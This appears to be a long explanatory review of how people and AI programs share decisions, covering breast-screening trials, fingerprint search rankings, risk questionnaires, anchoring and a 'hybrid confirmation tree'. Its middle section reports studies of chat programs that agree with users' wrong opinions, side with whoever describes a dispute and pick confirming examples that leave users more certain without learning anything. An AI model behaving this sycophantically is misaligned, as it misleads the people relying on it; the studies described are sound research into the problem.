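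A hospital could switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre might have the program go first on chest X-rays overnight, and the doctor go first when the centre is teaching residents. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he finds case allocation the most promising.

Case allocation is also the workflow his experiment supports most directly. The experiment did not test the other two, since no radiologist in it worked from a history a program had gathered or had help writing a report. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes in real clinics, with openly published results.

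### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence from real clinics, because many countries already have two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If the readers disagree, another reader or a panel settles the case (arbitration). Women with suspicious results return for further tests (recall). A program can replace one reader, add another reading, or sort the mammograms by risk.

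The Swedish MASAI trial tested sorting. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to screening with a program or to ordinary double reading. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effects of sorting from those of shared reading.

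Screening with the program caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the program increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and reduced reading work by 44%. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a normal result, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the program and 1.76 without it. That difference, reported in AusDoc's headline as a 12% cut, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial shows that interval cancers did not increase by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

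*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. The program tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged them unsuspicious. Radiologists chose when to use the program, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that protects against bias less well than random assignment.

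A Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), kept the two opinions most separate. The researchers hid the program's opinion until the human readers had made their final decision on each of 10,889 women. If the program then disagreed with a decision not to recall, people reviewed the case again. The researchers also used the data to simulate other arrangements, including one in which the program served as second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall.

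In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the records of 115,973 British women to simulate screening with Google's program in place of the second human reader.

| Study | Role of the program | Cancers detected, with and without the program | Human reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Sorting, plus help with detection | 29% more | 44% less |
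| Eisemann and colleagues | "Normal" tags and alerts | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 57% less if nobody read the tagged mammograms (simulated) |
| de Vries and colleagues | Extra reader | 10.7 and 9.7 per 1,000 | 6% more |
| de Vries and colleagues | Extra reader, and second reader for agreed negatives (partly simulated) | 10.7 and 9.7 per 1,000 | Up to 31% less |
| Kelly and colleagues | Replacement for the second reader (simulated) | 10.2 and 8.5–8.7 per 1,000 | 32% less |

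The studies measured work in different ways and covered different populations, so the rows cannot be used to rank the designs. The largest reductions in work come from designs in which fewer people read each mammogram. When the program was only an extra reader, it found more cancers but added work, and recalls rose by 11%.

These results look better than those of the chest X-ray experiment partly because the comparison was different. The screening studies compared a team that included a program with a team that did not. They did not test whether the team did better than the program alone, which is the standard most pairs failed to meet in the 2024 meta-analysis.

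### Do people and programs miss the same cancers?

A person and a program that look at the same image miss many of the same cancers, but each catches some that the other does not. In the replay by Kelly and colleagues, one human reader and the program found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. The program flagged only about a quarter of the cancers that the original screening had missed, both among those that appeared between screenings and among those found at the next screening three years later.

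In four of the five screening services, the program replaced a second human reader who could see the first reader's opinion, so part of the gain may have come from more independent judgement.

The radiologists' and the program's errors also tended to coincide on the chest X-rays. Among patients with the same panel diagnosis, the radiologists' unaided estimates were generally higher when the program's predictions were higher. How often errors coincide seems to depend on the task and the program, so a hospital would have to measure it locally.

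In Germany, the program's alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers in mammograms they had first judged unsuspicious, while radiologists found only 20 cancers among the mammograms it had tagged as normal. The comparison is uneven because the radiologists knew about the tags and spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have missed other cancers that the program had also missed.

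A program's separate findings are useful only if people accept the right ones. In Scotland, the program flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. People reviewed these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the other flags because earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and a few because the flagged area was a surgical scar or earlier tests had already cleared it. Background facts like these can make a second opinion worth having. But de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the follow-up data to show how many of the dismissed flags were correct.

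In another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, some of which arose because the program had replaced a human reader. They removed many of the program's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers came to light later. After arbitration, the arrangement with the program was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%. This is a more modest result than the simulated gain in the replay, and it suggests that human readers would reject some of the cancers the program finds.

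### What division costs

Dividing the evidence works best when the meaning of each part doesn't depend on the other, but often it does. A pale area on the image suggests pneumonia, and the absence of a cough suggests a healthy patient, but together they make cancer more likely. If the program reports only on the image and the clinician only on the symptoms, each may give a reasonable answer that leaves out cancer.

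Someone also has to combine the two judgments. If the clinician does it, she may repeat the radiologists' mistakes. If the program does it, she has a reason to exaggerate her estimate to get the outcome she wants, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues raise but do not test. If a third person does it, the added work offsets some of the work saved. In the replay by Kelly and colleagues, the program cut first and second readings by 46% but raised arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so in those services the extra work would fall on fewer people.

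Dividing the patients between the person and the program avoids the problem of combining their judgments, but nobody checks the cases that the program decides alone. Eisemann and colleagues simulated screening in which no radiologist read the mammograms that the program tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without the program, and recalls were 15% lower. But the simulated screening would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the group, which radiologists had found among the mammograms tagged as normal.

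That drawback would stay small only if the program kept performing as it did in the study. When Kelly and colleagues installed Google's program at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care, they used a threshold based on data from 2016. At that threshold, the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold. Excess recalls are easy to notice, but a program that had begun to miss cancers would recall fewer women and create less work. If no one else read those mammograms, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers months or years later.

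A screening service could still partly check the program by mixing a random sample of the mammograms it labels "normal", unmarked, into the radiologists' ordinary work. If the program cleared 57% of mammograms and radiologists read one in twenty of those, they would read about 3% of all mammograms for this check. But cancers are so rare among the mammograms it clears that even a large service would need a long time to detect a small decline in the program's accuracy.

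## What happens when one of them gathers the evidence the other judges?

In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists and the program read the same images, and neither chose what the other would see. In many other decisions, one side gathers the evidence and the other judges it. For example, a search program picks fingerprints out of a database for an examiner to compare, or a probation officer fills in a questionnaire that a program converts into a risk score. The side that gathers the evidence can influence the judgement without stating any opinion.

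### When the program selects and the person judges

An automated fingerprint identification system compares a mark from a crime scene with the prints in a police database, which may hold tens of millions. It returns a ranked list of the most similar prints, each with a score. An examiner then compares the mark with each print on the list and concludes that they come from the same finger (identification), that they don't (exclusion), or that she cannot tell (inconclusive).

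Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects the examiner's conclusion. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists, which required 55,200 comparisons. The examiners received the lists as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to take more care than usual.

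*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) gives the full design. The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality and a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints. Each examiner received one list per mark, with 10 candidates in half of the lists and 20 in the other half. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, just below the top, low down or at the bottom. Different examiners received the same mark with the match in different places, so the researchers could compare their conclusions about the same pair of prints. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after they had found a match.

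Examiners missed the true match, by excluding it or calling it inconclusive, in 26% of cases when it was at the top, 28% just below the top, 31% low down and 26% at the bottom. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). However, examiners spent longest on the top candidate, and they missed more matches when they compared quickly. Analysing place and time together, the researchers found that in quick comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss the match if it was below the top place. Its place mattered less in longer comparisons.

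According to the abstract of the 2012 article, position affected misses, but the full results support this only for quick comparisons. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers did not control how long examiners took, and an examiner may give up quickly on a match that looks poor. In a further experiment with new prints, position had no overall effect on misses or comparison time, and the link between speed, position and misses was reversed.

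Examiners made only 49 false identifications in the 55,200 comparisons, and most involved the first or second candidate on the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, which cannot be right and may have been a slip with the mouse. The other 12, about one for every 300 lists, were also concentrated near the top.

The program ranks candidates by their similarity to the mark, so examiners might have chosen the top ones for their appearance and not their rank. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. But an examiner who failed to recognise the true match could still mistake the most similar wrong print for it. In another experiment, they shuffled some of the lists, which could have separated the effects of appearance and rank. The 31 false identifications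 in that experiment also clustered near the top, but they analysed position for the shuffled and unshuffled lists together.

### Why a larger database produces closer non-matches

A search finds the most similar prints in the database, whether or not the person who left the mark is in it. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger whose print closely resembles the mark. If a proportion p of people have such a print, a search of N people will turn up about N × p of them.

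Suppose one person in ten million has a print similar enough to fool an examiner. If the police already have a suspect because a witness named him, the chance that he is such a look-alike is one in ten million. A search of 3,000 people would find 0.0003 look-alikes on average, and a search of 50 million would find five. If the person who left the mark is also in the larger database, the examiner has six candidates she cannot tell apart, each with about a one in six chance of being the right one. The same similarity is therefore strong evidence against the witness's suspect but weak evidence against someone found only by searching the larger database.

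After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, examiners wrongly matched a man to a fingerprint found in the investigation. Dror and Wertheim note that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that investigators could find such a similar print only because a computer system could search tens of millions. They argue that examiners should require greater similarity when a candidate comes from a large search. None of the dozens of laboratories they examined seemed to have guidance on this.

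Examiners can still reject most close non-matches. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, which the researchers had chosen to resemble the results of searching the prints of more than 58 million people. Only 0.1% of decisions about non-matching pairs were false identifications, and five examiners made all of them. Missed matches, or false exclusions, were far more common, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. But even when the error rate per comparison is low, errors can add up if each search produces 10 or 20 candidates.

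### When the person supplies the program's input

Probation officers and prison staff often use questionnaires to estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime. Some items come from records, such as the number of earlier convictions, while others require judgement, such as whether the person accepts responsibility for what they did. The officer enters the answers, and a program combines them into a score.

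An officer who has read a man's file and thinks he is dangerous may record his remorse as insincere because he kept looking at the floor when he apologised during the interview. A colleague who thought him harmless might take the same behaviour for shame and record the remorse as sincere. If six items each leave room for a one-point difference, two honest officers could score the same man 17 and 11. With a threshold of 15 for "high risk", the program would confirm what each officer already thought.

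An officer's expectations can affect a risk score, so it is a mistake for her to read the score as a second opinion. Suppose that when officers have no prior view, 60% of people who later reoffend get a high score, as do 30% of those who don't. A high score then doubles the odds that a person will reoffend. When an officer expects trouble, those figures might be 95% and 85%, so a high score multiplies the odds by only 95/85, or about 1.12. If she put the risk at 60% beforehand, a high score should raise her estimate to 63%. If she treats the score as independent of her expectations, she will raise it to 75%.

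A low score from the same officer would be stronger evidence than usual, because it would go against her expectations. It should lower her estimate from 60% to 33%, whereas a low score from an officer with no prior view should lower it only to 46%. These figures are illustrative, and the real effect depends on how many items require judgement and how much freedom the scoring instructions allow.

Even a perfectly fair officer already knows every answer she enters, so the program has no evidence about the man that she lacks. The score can still help if the developer used past cases to decide how much each answer should count, because the officer may give too much weight to a bad interview and too little to the man's age. But it can't correct mistakes in what she observed.

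### When a question gives away the hoped-for answer

People who use a chat program supply its input in their own words, and those words often reveal which answer they want, as in "Isn't this shadow just an old scar?" The program may then agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. One likely cause is training in which people rate the program's answers, since they may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

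Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available language models. They asked each question without a user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was incorrect. Average accuracy was 0.57 without an opinion and about 0.41 when the user attributed an incorrect answer to an expert. Hedged opinions, such as "I am not very sure", had the least influence, and users' claims to be experts themselves made almost no difference.

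The largest fall, to 0.28, came when the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and then asked what "we" think. This result probably exaggerates sycophancy, because X is a reasonable literal answer to that question. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, but no better at recovering from their own errors.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chat programs both sides of the same disputes. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for flattery that draws on an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one dispute, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. They asked for a one-word verdict on each version and counted how often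 a program cleared both parties.

DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes when the researchers used the interface for software developers, but in only 43.0% when they used the ordinary chat website. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the developer interface. The same model can give different results depending on how people access it, perhaps because companies add instructions to their consumer products. Most earlier tests of sycophancy used only the developer interface.

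A program could clear both the mother and her son without having a tendency to please its users. Their accounts emphasise different facts, and a reader who saw only one might side with whoever wrote it. Either way, the verdict tells the user little about how the dispute would look to someone who had heard the other side, because she chose the facts it was based on.

### Does an agreeable program mislead people?

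Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how a program can mislead a careful reasoner without saying anything false. The person has a guess, h, and asks for evidence. An impartial program picks an example, d, according to how the world works. A sycophantic one picks d from the examples that would be likely if h were true. The person updates in the normal way, by Bayes' rule, as if the program were impartial:

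P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Suppose 100 people are trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. They all think two rules are equally likely: "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. Fifty people guess the narrower rule, so the program shows them sets such as 8-10-12, and their belief in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. The other 50 guess "any even numbers". By chance, five of them see a set that goes up by two, and their belief in the narrower rule rises to 91% as well. The remaining 45 see a set that breaks the narrower rule, so their belief in it falls to zero.

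The average belief in the narrower rule is now 55 × 91 / 100, or 50%, the same as at the start. As a group, the 100 people have learned nothing, although each of them has become more certain of one rule. The result would be the same whichever rule was true, because the program chose its examples to fit the guesses.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people recruited online. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence, then received three more numbers from a chat program and tried again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The program followed one of five sets of instructions.

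| How the program chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| With instructions to flatter the person | 11.8% | not stated |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified program did no better than one instructed to confirm each guess. Every set in the random, fitting and contradicting conditions obeyed the true rule, so these groups differed only in which true examples they saw. However, the task suits the theory well, because people tend to guess a rule that is too narrow, and examples that fit their guess cannot reveal that mistake. But checking examples that fit can be a good strategy when what a person is looking for is rare.

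Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite effect on people's choices. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, giving it away and forecasting a stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then chose either without help or after chatting with a program. The program gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the chats moved people away from their leanings and brought those who leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chats to push people further apart.

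Accuracy also rose slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the program to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but people still did not become more extreme than those who had no chat. The researchers suggest that the program's information outweighed its flattery. This would explain the difference from the number task, where the examples were the only evidence. A program that favours the user's view can still help her if it mentions something she had overlooked, but it is more dangerous when it only adds examples that support what she already believes.

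### Would the opposite view have produced a different output?

One way to check for these effects is to ask whether the output would have differed if someone with the opposite view had prepared the input. If so, the output partly repeats the view of whoever prepared it.

People often cannot tell from the output alone. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a highly sycophantic chat program and a less sycophantic one, and 12 of them noticed no difference. One participant blamed her own poor questions for doing worse with the sycophantic program. (Users of either program see only the answers to the questions they happened to ask.)

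A user can check a chat program's answer in a few minutes by asking the question again as someone who hopes for the opposite answer. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, ending with "am I right?", and then asked the same about the left. The first answer listed specific criticisms of the right, while the second mostly asked the user to explain her concerns.

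A single pair of answers proves little, because a program can answer the same question differently each time. Klem and Peters asked the chat websites every question three times. The programs' verdicts on a dispute were classified the same way all three times in 91% of cases, but their longer answers were classified consistently in only 76%. A user should therefore ask each version of a question a few times before deciding that the wording made the difference.

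To check whether a risk score depends on who fills in the questionnaire, a second officer with a different view of the person being assessed could score the same file. A large gap between the totals would show that it does, and the individual answers would show where the officers disagreed. In a fingerprint search, the program prepares the input for the examiner, so the equivalent test is to change the order of the candidates and see whether the examiner's conclusion changes.

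An output can pass the check and still be wrong. For example, two officers can agree on a score because both relied on the same mistaken police report. A difference is also not always a sign of bias, since someone with the opposite view may have included a relevant fact that the first person left out.

### What the remedies cost

A fingerprint laboratory could shuffle its candidate lists so that the order no longer suggests an answer. Dror and Wertheim say this would be simple, but they do not yet recommend it because the rank is useful information. Most of the matches these systems find are at the top of the list. Some laboratories let examiners stop once they find a match, so they need only one comparison if the match is first. If a list of 20 were shuffled, they would need an average of 10.5 comparisons.

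Shuffling might also make examiners miss more matches. In the experiment that shuffled some lists without telling the examiners, they missed more matches in the shuffled lists, but the later experiment found no such effect. Neither experiment tested the remedy fairly, because the examiners still expected a ranked list and saw candidates with other candidates' scores.

Hiding only the scores would be easier, but examiners would still see the order of the candidates, which seemed to influence them more. A stricter standard for candidates from large databases would reduce false identifications but increase missed matches, which are already the more common error.

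Having a second officer prepare the input takes staff time, and that officer may know less about the man. The first officer may have met him several times, while her colleague has only the file, which may include the first officer's notes. A probation service could limit the extra work by having a colleague score only the items that require judgement, or only a random sample of cases.

Asking a chat program a neutral question takes almost no effort. *SWAY* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which sycophancy was substantially higher when people made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person. But people do not always notice that their wording is one-sided. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" when they wanted to know about caffeine's effects in general. Leaving out a correct opinion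 can also make the program's answer less accurate, because correct opinions made the models in Seo and colleagues' study more accurate.

When the program is asked to argue against the user, its evidence still depends on the user's guess. In the number task, examples that contradicted the guess helped only about half as many people find the rule as random examples did. But the random examples were also the hardest for people to tolerate. Most of the people who saw them lost confidence without finding the rule, and 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose program kept agreeing with them.

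## Does it matter who judges first?

Even when a clinician gives the program neutral input, its output can sway her if she sees it before she has made up her mind. A clinic can arrange the order in four ways:

- **Program first.** The score is already on the screen when she opens the image.
- **Person first.** She records her own reading, then sees the score and may change her mind.
- **Separate.** She records her reading without ever seeing the score, and a fixed rule or another person combines the two.
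- **On request.** She sees the score only if she asks for it.

Only the separate order keeps her final judgement independent. If she goes first, only her initial reading is independent. With advice on request, her independence depends on how far she has got with her own judgement when she asks.

### The pull of the first opinion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first opinion or figure one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who reported in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

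Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees a score of 80% and settles on 52%, the estimate has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the score, which gives the score a weight of 0.3. In the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, that is about the average weight people give to advice in general, while family doctors who estimated cancer risk with the help of an algorithm averaged 0.54.

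Giving the program's answer a high weight is sometimes correct. If the clinician and the program are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between their answers. If her evidence is weaker than the program's, she should move more than halfway towards it. Anchoring does harm when she moves further towards the program than its evidence justifies, or when she stays too close to her own first opinion. If she judges first, her own opinion may become the anchor instead of the program's answer.

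*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of user reviews, found both anchoring effects. The summaries influenced readers most when they were negative and came before the reviews. Readers who had already seen the reviews often did not revise their opinion at all.

### Early experiments with delayed advice

In an influential experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals. Each person had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. Some worked alone. Others saw a simulated program's suggestion and explanation straight away, in some cases with a note on how confident it was. The rest had one of three delays:

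- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- they made their own choice first, and could then change it;
- they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the program was processing the image.

Taken together, the delays made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than they were when suggestions appeared immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, and the delays most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment supports slowing people down more than any particular order, because the 30-second wait gave them time to think but did not require them to form an opinion.

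Professionals can respond differently from people recruited online. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the program's results with each X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

The first group's final diagnoses matched the program's in 91% of cases and the second group's in 89%. This gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, and both groups easily agreed with the program on many of those absences. When the program flagged a finding as present, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

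Fogliato and colleagues could separate the effect of the program's flag from the strength of the evidence because the display showed a red triangle whenever the program's confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray, but radiologists who saw the program's results from the start reported 20% of those just below it and 48% of those just above. Radiologists who judged first reported 25% and 40%.

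Judging first made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% for the first group and 90% for the second. The program alone scored 94%. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who saw the program's results at once were more accurate than those who judged first when the program was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, differences of this size could be due to chance.

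The second group rarely used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the program. When they disagreed with the program, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion, and they found the program less useful. Recording an opinion protected them from the program's mistakes but also kept them from benefiting when the program was right.

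### When the person decides whether to ask

Advice on request lets a clinician skip the program when she feels sure. Buçinca and colleagues note another possible advantage, since people may resist advice they did not ask for, especially if it contradicts them. However, if she asks only when she is unsure, she will never discover the cases in which she is confident but wrong.

The name of this order can also mislead. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) calls it "parallel decision-making". People in the study looked at a picture of a bird and could then ask a program for the species. But the researchers deliberately chose birds that most people could not name, and someone who has no idea what the bird is has no opinion to keep independent, no matter when she asks the program.

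### What happened when pathologists saw a program's estimate?

Rosbach and colleagues tested anchoring on 28 people who work with tissue samples for a living, most of them pathologists. Each estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with a program's prediction on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. (Some of the same researchers had earlier studied confirmation bias in this field, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024).)

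The second round was in effect a program-first design, because the experts could see the prediction as they looked at the image. Their estimates from two weeks earlier showed what they thought without it.

To count clear errors, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If a laboratory sequences a sample with too few tumour cells, it may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 67 of the 560 second-round estimates, the expert switched from the opposite side of the threshold to the program's side. The program was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. So in about 7% of all second-round estimates, experts switched from a correct judgement to the program's incorrect one.

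The experts' average error nevertheless fell with the program's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two results are compatible because crossing a threshold is different from moving closer to the true figure. If the true figure is 45%, moving from 60% to 50% removes most of the error without crossing the threshold. If the true figure is 22%, moving from 20% to 30% adds only six points of error but makes the sample look fit for sequencing.

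Time pressure did not make these right-to-wrong changes more frequent, as there were 19 among 280 estimates both with and without a countdown. However, the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference may be due to chance, because each group had only 19 such cases and they varied widely.

The evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring is somewhat better. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the second estimate from the expert's first estimate and the program's prediction:

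| Condition | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the program's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

More experienced experts relied less on the program. All of them gave its prediction more weight (0.74) when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and less (0.30) when it was further away, which suggests they could partly tell good predictions from bad ones.

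These weights probably overstate the program's influence, because nobody made a second estimate without it. Suppose an expert first writes 40% for an image that contains 22% tumour cells, and the program predicts 20%. If she estimated again two weeks later without help, she would probably come closer to 22%, because 40% was an unusually bad estimate. She would have moved towards the program's prediction without seeing it. The same problem affects the gap between 0.30 and 0.74, since the program tends to be closer to the truth when the expert's first estimate was poor.

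Some of the 38 right-to-wrong changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, as experts are known to vary widely on this task. Everyone worked alone first and then with the program, so practice could explain part of the improvement. A comparison group that did both rounds alone would have shown how much inconsistency and practice contributed.

### A second person in place of advice

If people lean too much on a program when they see its answer early and too little when they see it late, a clinic could avoid showing it to them at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way of doing this that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. It works as follows for a yes-or-no decision:

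1. A person judges the case without seeing the program's answer.
2. The program judges the same case without the person's answer.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer is final.

The procedure resembles breast screening in which a program replaces the second reader and another person settles disagreements. At least one person always supports the final answer, but nobody has to decide whether to accept advice.

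Let pₕ be the chance that a person is right and pₐ the chance that the program is right. If all the judgements are independent and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is

pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)pₕ + (1 − pₕ)pₐpₕ.

For people who are right 70% of the time and a program that is right 80% of the time, the three terms are:

| Ways to reach the right answer | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
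| The first person and the program are both right | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56.0% |
| The first person is right, the program is wrong, and the second person is right | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 9.8% |
| The first person is wrong, the program is right, and the second person is right | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 16.8% |
| **Total** | | **82.6%** |

The tree is more accurate than either the person or the program alone, and the second person has to judge only 38% of cases. The tree still gets 17.4% of all cases wrong. The second person makes the wrong decision in 11.4% of all cases, and in the other 6% the first person and the program make the same mistake, so no one checks the case again.

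Part of the gain comes from adding a person. Three people who are each right 70% of the time would reach 78.4% by majority vote. If the third votes only when the first two disagree, that takes 2.42 human judgements per case on average, while the tree takes 1.38. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the method, compares the two on six sets of real decisions. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The advantage depends on the program being at least about as good as the people, and it shrinks when the program and the people tend to make the same errors.

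### The test on ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the program advises a person, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The ten datasets cover skin cancer, growths found during colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews, the tone of beer and book reviews, and whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, Berger and colleagues formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without the program, with one as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker. They compared the results with those of people who had received the program's advice.

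The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3. In four datasets the interval included zero, so the evidence is stronger for the overall gain than for a gain in every kind of task.

Ties arose in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, although the supplementary figures put the lowest rate at 20%. Accuracy depended on how these disagreements ended:

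| When the first person and the program disagreed | Person with advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Program right: sided with the program | 34% | 71% |
| Program wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, whether the program was right or wrong. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend and never saw the program's, so they sided with it only when they independently reached the same conclusion. They did so much more often when it was right, but they also made more than half of the same mistakes. People evidently tended to err on the same cases as the program, since if their errors had been unrelated, tie-breakers would have rejected its wrong answers about as often as they confirmed its right ones.

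The tree still came out ahead because the program was usually right. In about 21 of every 100 cases it disagreed with the first person and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. Multiplying these figures by the rates above gives a rough count of how many of those 34 disagreements each method would settle correctly:

| Who settles the disagreement | Program right (21 cases) | Program wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
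|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the program | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing its advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The program | 21 | 0 | 21 |

By this count, the tree gains 3.5 cases per 100 over the advisory arrangement, close to the pooled result, but it does no better than following the program every time. These averages come from ten very different tasks, and the tree beat the program in some of them. Even so, its main advantage in a typical dataset may be that it nearly matches the program's accuracy while ensuring that a person agrees with every decision.

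### Poor judgement of advice, or too little use of it?

People can misuse advice because they cannot tell good advice from bad, or because they are too reluctant or too willing to change their minds. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal (here, correct advice) from noise.

Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that she adopts and F the share of incorrect opposing advice that she adopts. If she keeps her answer whenever the program agrees with it, her accuracy is

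pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)(1 − F) + (1 − pₕ)pₐH.

If the person is right 70% of the time and the program 80%, as in the earlier example, the average rates from the datasets (H = 0.34 and F = 0.20) give a joint accuracy of 75.4%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the program alone.

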